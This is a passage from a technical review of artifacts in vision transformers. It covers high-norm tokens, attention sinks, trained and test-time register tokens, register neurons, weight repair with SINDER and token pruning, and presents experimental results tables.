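Training experiments gave some support for Shi and colleagues' explanation. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small model, the score rose from 50.1 to 59.8, although classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. The score was also low from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's high-norm tokens appear much later. But the score measures similarity between tokens and doesn't involve attention weights. A standard classifier discards the last layer's patch tokens, so their resemblance to [CLS] can't affect its prediction. The results are good evidence that object information spreads into background tokens even without high norms, but they don't change the finding that bright spots in the attention maps of models such as DINOv2-g coincide with high-norm tokens.

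### Strong attention, small contribution

A bright patch contributes little if its value vector is short, and Darcet and colleagues found a likely case of this in OpenCLIP, which has high-norm tokens. When they ran LOST on the model's value vectors, the similarity maps looked smooth, but spots appeared when they used keys or queries instead. They inferred that the value projection, the matrix that turns a token into its value vector, filters out whatever makes these tokens unusual. The outliers seem to lie in the matrix's null space, the set of vectors that it maps to zero.

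This observation comes from looking at maps, and a smooth map shows only that the values of these tokens don't stand out from their surroundings. Baxevanakis and colleagues found more direct evidence in the last layer of OpenCLIP-B, where the tokens with high output norms had unusually short value vectors.

These tokens received strong attention even though their keys were also short. A short key gives a score near zero before the softmax, and zero is the highest score if all the others are negative. Sun and colleagues observed something similar in language models, where most scores were negative and those of the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

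Such a token may have a purpose. A head may have nothing useful to add for a particular image, but its weights must still sum to 1. Attending to a token with a near-zero value vector lets the head add almost nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, looked for this behaviour in DINOv2-g. They examined attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from many others, and found two kinds:

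- **Null sinks** had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. They were concentrated in early and middle layers.
- **Broadcast sinks** had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every token. They were concentrated in deeper layers.

They then changed the value vectors and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. Setting a null sink's value to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with a sink's value from another image had a much smaller effect than using an ordinary token's value, so most of what these sinks send doesn't depend on the image. OpenAI's large CLIP model also had both kinds of sink.

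A sink's layer matters when reading a map. In the models that Fesser and colleagues studied, [CLS] was the main sink in early layers, and patch tokens were the main sinks in later ones. Some of the null sinks in DINOv2-g may therefore be [CLS] tokens, which a [CLS] map leaves out. A bright patch in the last layer is more likely to be a broadcast sink, which contributes something, but mostly the same thing for every image. The filtering in OpenCLIP is therefore not a general rule, and a map of attention weights looks the same whether or not a sink contributes anything.

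### What an artifact does to a reader

The first effect of an artifact is to stretch the colour scale. In a map of 196 patches, for example, 40 patches on a dog might have a weight of 0.010 each, 155 background patches 0.001 each, and one patch of sky 0.300, with the remaining weight on [CLS] itself. Each dog patch gets ten times as much attention as an ordinary background patch, and together the dog patches get more than the sky patch. But if the colours run from the lowest weight to the highest, the dog reaches only 3 percent of full brightness, and the map shows one bright patch on a nearly black background. Without the sky patch, the dog would appear at full brightness.

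Capping the scale, for instance at the 98th percentile, makes the dog visible again. The caption should then mention the cap, because the picture no longer shows that one patch received 30 percent of the attention. The sky patch also affects masks made with a threshold. If we keep the brightest patches that together hold 60 percent of the attention on patches, the mask contains the sky patch and only about half of the dog.

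An artifact can also mislead a reader about how the model made its prediction. If the attention map for a photo of a dog has a bright spot on an empty wall, the token at that spot has lost much of its information about the wall and may contain information about the dog, so the spot isn't good evidence that the model recognises the dog by the wall. The particular patch may not matter much either. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found two or three such tokens per image in CLIP's ViT-L/14. When they masked the strongest one in the middle layers, another token took over its role, and when they masked that one too, yet another replaced it. The tokens took over in a roughly fixed order.

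A model may still use the background, as a classifier might use the water around a boat. To test that, a researcher has to change the background in the image itself rather than remove the high-norm token inside the model. When Sun and colleagues set the two massive activations in CLIP to zero, accuracy fell. But those values are almost the same for every image, so the drop isn't evidence that the model relied on the patch of wall or sky where they appeared.

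## Register tokens trained into the model

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* tested the storage hypothesis by training three kinds of vision transformer with and without register tokens. If the hypothesis is right, these extra tokens should let patches keep their local information.

### What changes in the model

The method has three steps:

1. After the patch embedding, add a few extra tokens to the sequence. Like the [CLS] token, each starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image.
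2. Run all tokens through every layer. A register has its own query, key and value, so it can collect information from other tokens and pass information to them.
3. After the last layer, discard the registers and use the [CLS] and patch tokens as before.

Adding four registers lengthens the sequence for the 224-pixel example image from 197 tokens to 201. The training loss isn't applied to the registers' final states, so training shapes them only through their effect on other tokens. The loss doesn't explicitly require the model to store global information in them.

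Darcet and colleagues connected the mechanism with artifacts, but they credit the mechanism itself to Memory Transformers, a 2020 design in which Burtsev and colleagues improved machine translation by adding memory tokens to text.

Four registers increase the computation by less than 2 percent, and 16 increase it by up to 6 percent. Four registers add only 3,072 parameters to ViT-Base, which has 86 million. The main drawback is that the model has to be trained with registers from the start. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* avoids this by adding registers to a model that has already been trained.

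Registers also change how to draw an attention map. The [CLS] row now includes weights on the registers, which have no place in the image, so a script for a model with four registers has to drop five entries (the registers and [CLS] itself) instead of one. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured these weights in the last layer of DINOv2 models with four registers. In the small version, 17.9 percent of [CLS] attention went to registers. The share was 25.6 percent in the base version, where nearly all of it went to a single register. It is higher still in the large and giant versions, where Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that [CLS] draws more on registers than on patches.

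### Where the high norms go

Darcet and colleagues trained a base-size DeiT-III and a large DINOv2 on ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet, and a base-size OpenCLIP on licensed images with text. All three models had high-norm patch tokens when trained without registers, but none did when trained with them. For DINOv2, they also plotted the norms of the registers and found that all the remaining high-norm tokens were registers.

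The information moved along with the norms. Another DINOv2 experiment used linear probes to identify aircraft models from a single token. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Registers in the model | [CLS] | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 15.5 | 73.3 | – |
| One | 85.2 | 14.5 | – | 71.1 |

The register did almost as well as the high-norm patches it replaced, while normal patches did about as well as before. Normal patches also changed little on probes for local information. The probes identified their position 66.3 percent of the time without registers and 65.8 percent with four, and the error in reconstructing their pixels went from 15.9 to 16.0. So registers restore the patches that would have become high-norm tokens, but don't make the other patches noticeably more local.

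This is good evidence for the storage part of the hypothesis, though not for retrieval. When the model has a spare token, it stores the same kind of information there instead of in the sky patches.

Darcet and colleagues trained large DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to find out how many a model needs. A single register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and brought most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation, where results peaked at a moderate number of registers. ImageNet accuracy improved with more registers. The team used four in its main experiments.

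### Accuracy before and after

To check whether removing artifacts made the features worse, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on the frozen features for three tasks: classification on ImageNet, segmentation on ADE20k and depth estimation on NYUd. Depth estimation is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | NYUd depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 |
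| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 |

Registers removed the high-norm patches from all three models, but only DINOv2 improved on all three tasks. DeiT-III hardly changed, and OpenCLIP improved only in depth estimation. A model's attention maps can therefore become much cleaner without its performance improving much.

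Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test in 2026, but only for DINOv2, because the other models had no published versions with registers. They used Meta's official DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million images, and the official classifiers.

| DINOv2 | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without registers | 81.15 | 84.33 | 86.12 | 86.90 |
| With registers | 81.65 | 84.71 | 86.80 | 87.29 |

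The classification gains are small but appear at every model size. The small and base models have no high-norm tokens to remove, yet they gained about as much as the giant one, so removing artifacts can't fully explain the improvement. In the earlier experiment, too, ImageNet accuracy kept rising after the first register had removed the visible artifacts. The extra tokens may help by letting the model do more computation.

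The advantage also depends on the classifier. When Parodi and colleagues trained one on [CLS] alone, with only 40 images per class, the models with registers did worse. Accuracy was 73.2 percent for the small DINOv2 without registers and 67.3 percent with them, and the base model showed a similar drop. This may be because class information is harder to read from [CLS] alone in the models with registers, but the comparison doesn't test that.

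Since registers contain global information, Baxevanakis and colleagues tried giving them to the classifier instead of discarding them. They trained new classifiers on three combinations of tokens, each of which included the average of the patch tokens.

| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and patch average | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], patch average and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
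| Patch average and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding registers slightly lowered accuracy in two models and raised it by 0.12 points in the third, a difference that Baxevanakis and colleagues say may be due to chance. The registers probably repeat what [CLS] already contains. The accuracy in the last row might suggest that registers can replace [CLS], particularly in the large model, but without a test of the patch average alone, it isn't clear how much of that accuracy comes from the registers.

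### Finding objects with LOST

The investigation of artifacts began with LOST, the object-discovery method that compares patches by their features, so LOST was a natural test of registers. The table shows its CorLoc scores (the percentage of images with a correct box) without and with registers.

| Model | VOC 2007, without / with | VOC 2012, without / with | COCO 20k, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
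| DINOv2 | 35.3 / 55.4 | 40.2 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 / 27.1 | 13.1 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 / 37.1 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 31.0 / 27.9 |

The gains with LOST for DINOv2 and DeiT-III are far larger than those in segmentation. A likely reason is that LOST has no training step in which it could learn to ignore unusual tokens. It starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, so one strange token in the background can make it search in the wrong place. A linear segmentation model labels each patch separately, so a few bad patches have little effect on its results.

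Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the original DINO (61.9 on VOC 2007), so artifacts account for much of the gap but not all of it. The larger DINOv2 may differ in other ways that affect LOST, such as how similar its features are for patches of the same object.

OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers on all three datasets, although Darcet and colleagues wrote in the table's caption that registers make "all models significantly more viable" for object discovery. For LOST, they used keys from DINOv2 but values from OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. OpenCLIP's values were already free of visible artifacts, so there were none for the registers to remove.

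That explains the missing gain but not the drop of 1.7 to 3.1 points. All the scores come from the same pair of trained models, so the three datasets don't independently confirm the drop. Ordinary variation between training runs could have caused it.

Scores from different model families are also hard to compare. Darcet and colleagues used different features across families and manually added a constant to the dot products between patches, which shifts LOST's threshold for counting two patches as similar. Comparing each model with its own version with registers is more informative than ranking the three families.

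### The registers' own attention maps

An attention map can show where a register, rather than [CLS], collects information. Darcet and colleagues drew such maps for a model with four registers. In their example, some registers attended to different objects in the scene, although the training didn't require this. They compared this behavior to slot attention, a method designed to assign different objects to different vectors.

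In last-layer maps averaged over a random set of ImageNet-22k images, one register attended more to the borders of the image, and another slightly more to the upper part. All four registers had broad maps like that of [CLS], whereas an ordinary patch token attended mostly to a small area.

These observations are weak evidence that registers divide a scene into objects. Darcet and colleagues describe the object maps as coming from "selected registers" and don't measure how well the maps match objects. The averages show that registers attend more to certain positions, so two registers could attend to different objects just because the objects are in different places.

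Using the last layer's map is also a problem because a register's attention there determines only its own final state, which the model discards. The map therefore shows a calculation that affects neither the output nor the training loss. The registers contribute to the last layer through their keys and values, which depend on where the registers attended in earlier layers.

Parodi and colleagues tested whether register contents matter by replacing them after every layer in small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The replacements were zeros, the average register over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers from other images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and mean IoU for segmentation on PASCAL VOC 2012.

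| Registers | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv3, ImageNet | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers with zeros did great damage, but zeros are unlike anything the layers received during training. The other replacements made almost no difference. Even if one register attended to a dog and another to a ball, registers from a photograph of a kitchen would apparently have worked just as well. This extends the finding by Sun and colleagues, who replaced registers with their averages and tested only classification.

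A probe could still predict the class of an image from a single register, so registers do contain information about the image, but these tasks don't require it. The result covers small and base models with frozen features. It may not extend to the large and giant models, where [CLS] relies more on the registers. Parodi and colleagues also leave open whether the registers' contents matter after further training or in tasks such as image generation.

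### Registers in later models

Four registers have become a common choice. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, used four in their largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Without registers, high-norm patches appeared in this model too, mostly in the background. To choose a remedy, they trained versions for 150,000 steps, compared with a million in the first phase of the full training, and tested two alternatives borrowed from language models:

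- **Attention bias** adds one learned key and one learned value to each attention layer. Every token can attend to this extra entry, whose contents are the same for every image.
- **Value gating** adds a learned constant vector to the output of attention.

| Method | ADE20k mIoU | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53.2 | 86.4 |
| Four registers | 53.0 | 86.6 |
| Attention bias | 52.7 | 86.5 |
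| Value gating | 52.2 | 86.3 |

Registers removed all the high-norm patches, whereas the attention bias left some. Value gating removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms overall. The attention bias resembles a register that can't collect information. Its partial success suggests that some high-norm tokens serve mainly as a place to send unneeded attention, but that high-norm tokens also have other roles.

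Siméoni, Vo and colleagues write that registers gave the best performance, but this is true only for ImageNet. The model with no remedy was best at segmentation, by 0.2 points. At this stage of training, the clearest reason to choose registers was that they gave cleaner patch norms. The researchers didn't test other numbers of registers because of the cost.

Registers also didn't prevent a second problem that appeared later in training. Patch norms stayed stable, but patches came to resemble unrelated patches and the [CLS] token, and segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Gram anchoring addresses this by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself that still had good patch features:

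$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $X_S$ contains the current model's patch features and $X_G$ contains those of the earlier version. Each row is one patch's feature vector, scaled to length 1, so the products contain the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss therefore lets the features change as long as their similarities stay close to the old ones. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps of adding this loss.

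A third irregularity affects feature-norm maps. In the DINOv3 models with registers, a few feature dimensions have very large values in every patch of every image. These shared values dominate the norms and hide differences between patches, so a feature-norm map made before the final layer normalisation may look smooth. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues recommend applying this normalisation, which scales the values down, before using the features.

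Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also made four registers standard in *ViT-5*, their updated vision transformer design, but found that simply adding them lowered accuracy. They traced the problem to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are.

If a register stays unrotated, its dot product with a patch depends on the patch's position. Suppose a register's query and a patch's key are two-dimensional and point the same way before rotation. Rotating the key by 60 degrees halves their dot product, and a 90-degree rotation reduces it to zero. The register then attends more to certain positions regardless of what the image shows there. Wang, Ren and colleagues corrected this by giving registers a separate rotary embedding with a much higher frequency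 base, which controls how the angles change with position. The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy.

| Version of ViT-5 | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Registers without rotation | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Registers with the same frequency base as patches | 82.05 | 84.00 | 84.59 |
| Registers with a higher frequency base | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

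Giving registers the same frequency base as patches only cancelled the loss, while the higher base gained 0.12 to 0.25 points over having no registers. The differences are small, but the same versions were best and worst at all three model sizes. The number of registers mattered even less. In the base model, four registers gave 84.16 percent, and 16 or 64 gave 84.12.

DINOv3 also uses rotary embeddings, so it could have a similar bias. The design comparison in *ViT-5* doesn't answer this, because it lists DINOv3 as having no rotary embedding. Wang, Ren and colleagues show cleaner attention maps for ViT-5 than for DeiT-III, but they credit registers and rotary embeddings together, so the maps don't isolate the effect of either.

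Four registers at the input aren't the best choice for every model. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that generate images directly as pixels. A 12-layer model performed about the same with registers in every layer as with none, but adding them only from the fifth layer onwards helped. 32 registers worked best. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, gives each image its own registers and uses them to exchange information between images. It also keeps the registers at the output, where they proved useful for later tasks.

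## The neurons that create high-norm tokens, and how to move them

Trained registers remove high-norm patches, but they require a new training run and don't show what produces the high norms. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman found a few neurons in already trained models that control which patches become high-norm, and used them to move the high norms out of the image patches.

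### From one layer to ten neurons

Their main example is OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through it and recorded the highest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6. The strongest [CLS] attention to a patch rose sharply only after that, so the token gains its high norm before it attracts attention.

Each MLP in ViT-Base has 3,072 neurons. A neuron computes one number from the token, its activation, and has a learned output vector. The MLP multiplies each output vector by the activation and adds the results to the token. Apart from a constant term, the update for token $i$ is

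$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_n a_n(z_i)\, w_n$$

where $a_n(z_i)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for that token and $w_n$ is the neuron's output vector. If a neuron has an enormous activation for a patch of sky, the sky token becomes much longer in the direction of $w_n$.

Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently high activations at the positions of high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues call such neurons register neurons, and they find them with a simple search:

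1. Choose the layer where high norms first appear, and a norm above which a patch token counts as an outlier.
2. Run a small set of images through the model and note where the outliers are after that layer.
3. Average the activations of every neuron up to and including that layer at those positions.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

In OpenCLIP, the search for neurons that create high-norm tokens kept 10 of about 37,000. In the large DINOv2, which has 24 layers, the high norms appeared at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out. For this model, the search used a norm threshold of 150 and kept 45 neurons.

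In the large DINOv2 model, the highest patch norm drops in the last layer, so Jiang and colleagues looked for outliers one layer earlier. This drop may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found that bright spots in the same model's attention map often had no counterpart in its feature-norm map. A token could enter the last layer with a high norm and attract attention there, then leave with an ordinary norm.

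### Moving an artifact

A neuron that is active wherever an artifact occurs might cause the artifact or merely respond to the same patches. To find out, Jiang and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation over all patches to a patch $p$ of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else:

$$a_n(z_p) \leftarrow \max_j a_n(z_j), \qquad a_n(z_i) \leftarrow 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq p$$

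In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the chosen patch took on the high norm and the strong [CLS] attention, and the original outliers disappeared. The researchers could also arrange the artifacts into shapes on the attention map.

The high-norm tokens did not move in either of two control experiments. One applied the same treatment to randomly chosen neurons, and the other gave random neurons the high activations of the register neurons. A high activation is therefore not enough, and the direction of the neuron's output vector matters too. The output vectors of OpenCLIP's register neurons have large values in the same few dimensions, such as 408 and 579, while those of random neurons do not. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that the high norm of these tokens comes from very large values in fixed dimensions.

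The experiment is strong evidence that register neurons determine where the artifacts appear. It also shows that any patch can become high-norm, not just one of plain background.

It isn't clear why the neurons normally respond to plain background. In OpenCLIP, changing register neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changes the activations in layer 6, so the positions of the high-norm tokens are at least partly set before their norms jump. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only neurons and that attention layers or position embeddings could contribute. Position embeddings are a plausible cause, since a flaw in how the DINOv2 training code resized them made that model's outliers form stripes. Lazy aggregation, which Shi and colleagues describe, would help explain why training favours background patches, but not what in those patches activates the neurons.

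The mechanism may also differ between models. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares sinks in five model families, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, and concludes that similar-looking sinks arise from different mechanisms.

### Hiding a word under an artifact

If a high-norm token loses the information from its own patch, placing an artifact on part of an image should hide that part from the model. Jiang and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. CLIP may then match a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod" to the word instead of the fruit.

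The researchers tested about 1,000 such images from 100 classes on OpenAI's original CLIP. They used a text detector to find the largest piece of text in each image, then moved the high-norm activations onto the patches containing it. This reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Painting over the text with the region's average colour reduced it to 7.6 percent. The researchers conclude that the model loses the information in those patches instead of passing it to others.

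Attention maps may also be misleading here. In the earlier experiments, strong [CLS] attention followed the artifacts to their new positions. If it does so here too, the written word will be the brightest part of the map even though it no longer affects the answer.

### Registers without training

A test-time register applies the same operation to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues add a token of zeros to the sequence and pass it through the layers with the other tokens. They move the register neurons' highest activations to it without changing the model's weights.

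They tested the effect on object discovery with LOST, whose results had improved so much when DINOv2 was trained with registers. The table gives CorLoc scores.

| Dataset | DINOv2 | DINOv2, trained registers | DINOv2, test-time register | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| VOC 2012 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
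| COCO 20k | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

On VOC 2007, the test-time register gave DINOv2 90 percent of the improvement from trained registers. This result is also better evidence that artifacts were the problem, because the model's weights are unchanged, while a model trained with registers comes from a different training run and may differ in other ways. OpenCLIP gained almost nothing, probably because its value vectors already filter out much of the background noise. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers tried queries, keys and values from the last four layers and reported the best result for each model.

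The results of linear probes on the patch tokens changed less. For DINOv2, segmentation on ADE20k rose from 48.2 to 49.1 mIoU, the same score as with trained registers, and depth estimation error fell by about 2 percent. Classification accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same.

The register contained a lot of information about the image. In DINOv2, a linear probe on this token alone classified 84.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly. The token starts as zeros and has no patch of its own, so it must collect this information from other tokens through attention. Starting it from random numbers or from the average patch token made almost no difference.

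One test-time register was enough to remove the artifacts. When the researchers split the activations among five registers, the combined vector sent to other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the vector from a single register. They also tried replacing a trained model's four registers with one token that took the largest value from the four in each dimension. The similarity was 0.834, which suggests that trained registers mostly hold large activations but also serve some other function.

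### Cleaner maps and object masks

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether removing artifacts helps attention maps outline objects. They used the same 4,276 ImageNet images, with human-made masks, that Chefer and colleagues had used to test their heatmaps. For each image, they averaged the last layer's [CLS] maps over heads and turned the result into a foreground mask. Average precision, in the last row, measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

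| Measure | DINOv2 | DINOv2, trained registers | DINOv2, test-time register | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Average precision | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

The test-time register raised DINOv2's IoU by only 0.6 points, although it had raised the LOST score on VOC 2007 by 21.6 points. A few artifact patches spoil only a small part of a mask but can make LOST fail completely. OpenCLIP's IoU rose by 5.3 points, perhaps because its original maps had more artifacts, but its pixel accuracy fell.

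DINOv2 with trained registers had the lowest IoU in the table but the highest pixel accuracy, even though its maps look much cleaner than the plain model's. Masks that are too small can produce this combination. Suppose an object fills 20 percent of a picture. A mask that covers 18 of those 20 percentage points, plus 14 points of background, has an IoU of 53 and labels 84 percent of the pixels correctly. A mask that covers only 8 points of the object and no background has an IoU of 40 but labels 88 percent correctly. The cleaner maps may mark the object's most distinctive part and miss the rest. The model also comes from a separate training run, so the registers may not be the cause of these scores.

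### Artifacts in a vision-language model

Artifacts can spread from an image encoder to the language model that uses it. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. Jiang and colleagues moved the activations of 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons to a test-time register and withheld this register from the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks, which include reading text and interpreting charts, stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model apparently didn't need whatever global information the high-norm tokens had contained.

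The maps changed much more than the scores. The researchers averaged the language model's attention from the answer to the image tokens over all layers and heads. With the original encoder, this map had bright spots at the positions of the high-norm tokens, and adding the register removed them. In one example, the cleaned map highlighted parking space 32, whose number the researchers say looks like 28 upside down. This hints at how the model reached its answer, but the evidence is only example pictures. A firmer test would be to change the number in the photograph and check whether the answer changes.

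### Why deleting the activations does harm

The simplest way to remove the artifacts is to set the register neurons to zero for every token, but this also makes the model less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues did it to OpenCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent in zero-shot classification, where the model matches images to written class names without a trained classifier. Moving the activations to a register didn't reduce accuracy, so the model needs them, but they don't have to be on an image patch.

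What it needs seems to be mostly a constant. Sun and colleagues had proposed an attention bias like the one later tested for DINOv3, with an extra learned key and value $v'$ in each head. The output for token $i$ then becomes

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j + A'_i\, v'$$

where $A'_i$ is the attention weight on the extra key, and all the weights together still sum to 1. When they trained the language model GPT-2 in this way, it developed no massive activations, the very large numbers that make these tokens long.

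Jiang and colleagues adapted this idea to an already trained OpenCLIP model. They averaged the keys and values of a test-time register over 1,000 images, added these averages to each head, and set the register neurons to zero. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, and no layer still had high-norm tokens.

This fills a gap in the evidence from Sun and colleagues, whose CLIP experiment fixed only the two largest activations. The averaged keys and values replace everything the token contributes to attention, and they contain nothing about the particular image. OpenCLIP therefore doesn't need the image information in its high-norm tokens for zero-shot classification, even though probes can find it there. Other tasks might still use it.

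Sun and colleagues similarly found that, in the giant DINOv2 with four registers, one register contained all the massive activations and received most of the last layer's [CLS] attention. In MAE, whose attention maps have no artifacts, one dimension had a large value in every token, and no massive activations were confined to a few tokens.

A later experiment suggests that registers help keep representations stable. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) studied layer 8 of small DINOv2 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Deleting the five most active features from registers lowered the similarity between the original and changed patch representations by 48.17 percent. Doing the same to "outlier" patch tokens lowered it by only 0.31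 percent. The researchers conclude that registers matter far more for stable representations, while outliers mainly carry texture and background.

The comparison is weak because the small DINOv2 has no clear high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues used the 2.37 percent of patches with the highest norms, which are probably ordinary patches in this model. For registers, deleting the five lowest-ranked features did almost as much damage (47.05 percent), so the damage hardly depended on which features they deleted. Much of the damage may come from replacing the register with the autoencoder's imperfect copy.

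They offer a different explanation, that the registers have limited spare capacity. Replacing one register with its average had little effect, but replacing a second as well lowered the similarity by about 0.50. This is hard to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues' finding that replacing all the registers of the small DINOv2 with averages caused no loss in segmentation.

### Repairing the weights

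Wang, Zhang and Salzmann removed high-norm tokens from the giant DINOv2 model by changing its weights. Their method, SINDER, builds on their finding that the direction of these tokens can be predicted from the weights alone. They call the tokens singular defects, after the singular vectors that give this direction.

This calculation explains the direction of high-norm tokens and their growth in length, but not where they appear, because it treats each layer as one matrix applied identically to every token. Register neurons could explain the position, since they are active at only a few patches. The two accounts are compatible, although their evidence comes from different sizes of DINOv2.

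For each training image, the repair works as follows:

1. Starting from the first layer, compare the direction of every patch token with the predicted defect direction.
2. Stop at the first layer with at least three tokens that match this direction unusually well.
3. For each of these tokens $x_t$, compute a target $\tilde{x}_t$, a weighted average of the surrounding 3 × 3 patches that favours those with the least resemblance to a defect.
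4. Adjust the preceding ten layers to bring the defective tokens closer to their targets.

The loss is the average distance over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of defective tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert x_t - \tilde{x}_t \rVert$$

To preserve what the model has learned, the repair decomposes each weight matrix into $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $S$ contains the factors by which the matrix stretches them. It trains only $S$ and leaves the query and key matrices unchanged. A looser version, which trained $S$ for all matrices as well as the constant terms, had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 6.64 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.51 percent for the final method. The repair used 30,000 unlabelled images and took about six hours on one GPU.

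| Giant DINOv2 | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear probe | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| ADE20k mIoU, linear probe | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| VOC 2012 mIoU, unsupervised | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| NYUd depth error, linear probe | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |

SINDER did best at segmentation and at depth estimation with a linear probe, but with a more complex depth decoder it was slightly worse than the other two models. Part of the gain may come from SINDER's loss, which rewards tokens that resemble their neighbours. In the unsupervised test on VOC 2012, the model with trained registers scored 6.9 points below the original, much as it did in the ImageNet mask test. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it scored 1.9 points above the original with the same method, so registers don't consistently hurt segmentation.

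The repaired DINOv2 lost only 0.24 points in classification, whereas OpenCLIP lost 15.7 when its register neurons were turned off. This may be because SINDER retrains the layers, which lets the model adapt. The [CLS] token could also have taken over the constant role.

### When pruning removes the high-norm tokens

Some programs save computation by pruning, which means dropping patch tokens partway through the model. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, tested what happens if high-norm tokens are among those dropped. They kept random square groups of patches that made up about 10 percent of the image, ran the remaining layers on these alone, and repeated this 1,000 times per image. To score a patch $i$, they compared the average probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ between the runs that kept it and those that dropped it:

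$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\hat{y}} \mid i \text{ kept}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\hat{y}} \mid i \text{ dropped}\big]$$

Seven of the eight models tested kept their original prediction in 37 to 61 percent of runs when pruned halfway through. SigLIP 2, an image-text model, did so in only 8.7 percent. It has neither a [CLS] token nor registers, so its high norms form on patches, which pruning can remove. The table shows the effect of protecting additional tokens at layer 6. The last column measures how much of the positive impact lies outside the object's bounding box, where 1 means it is spread evenly over the image.

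| Protected tokens in SigLIP 2 | Prediction unchanged (%) | Impact outside the box |
|---|---|---|
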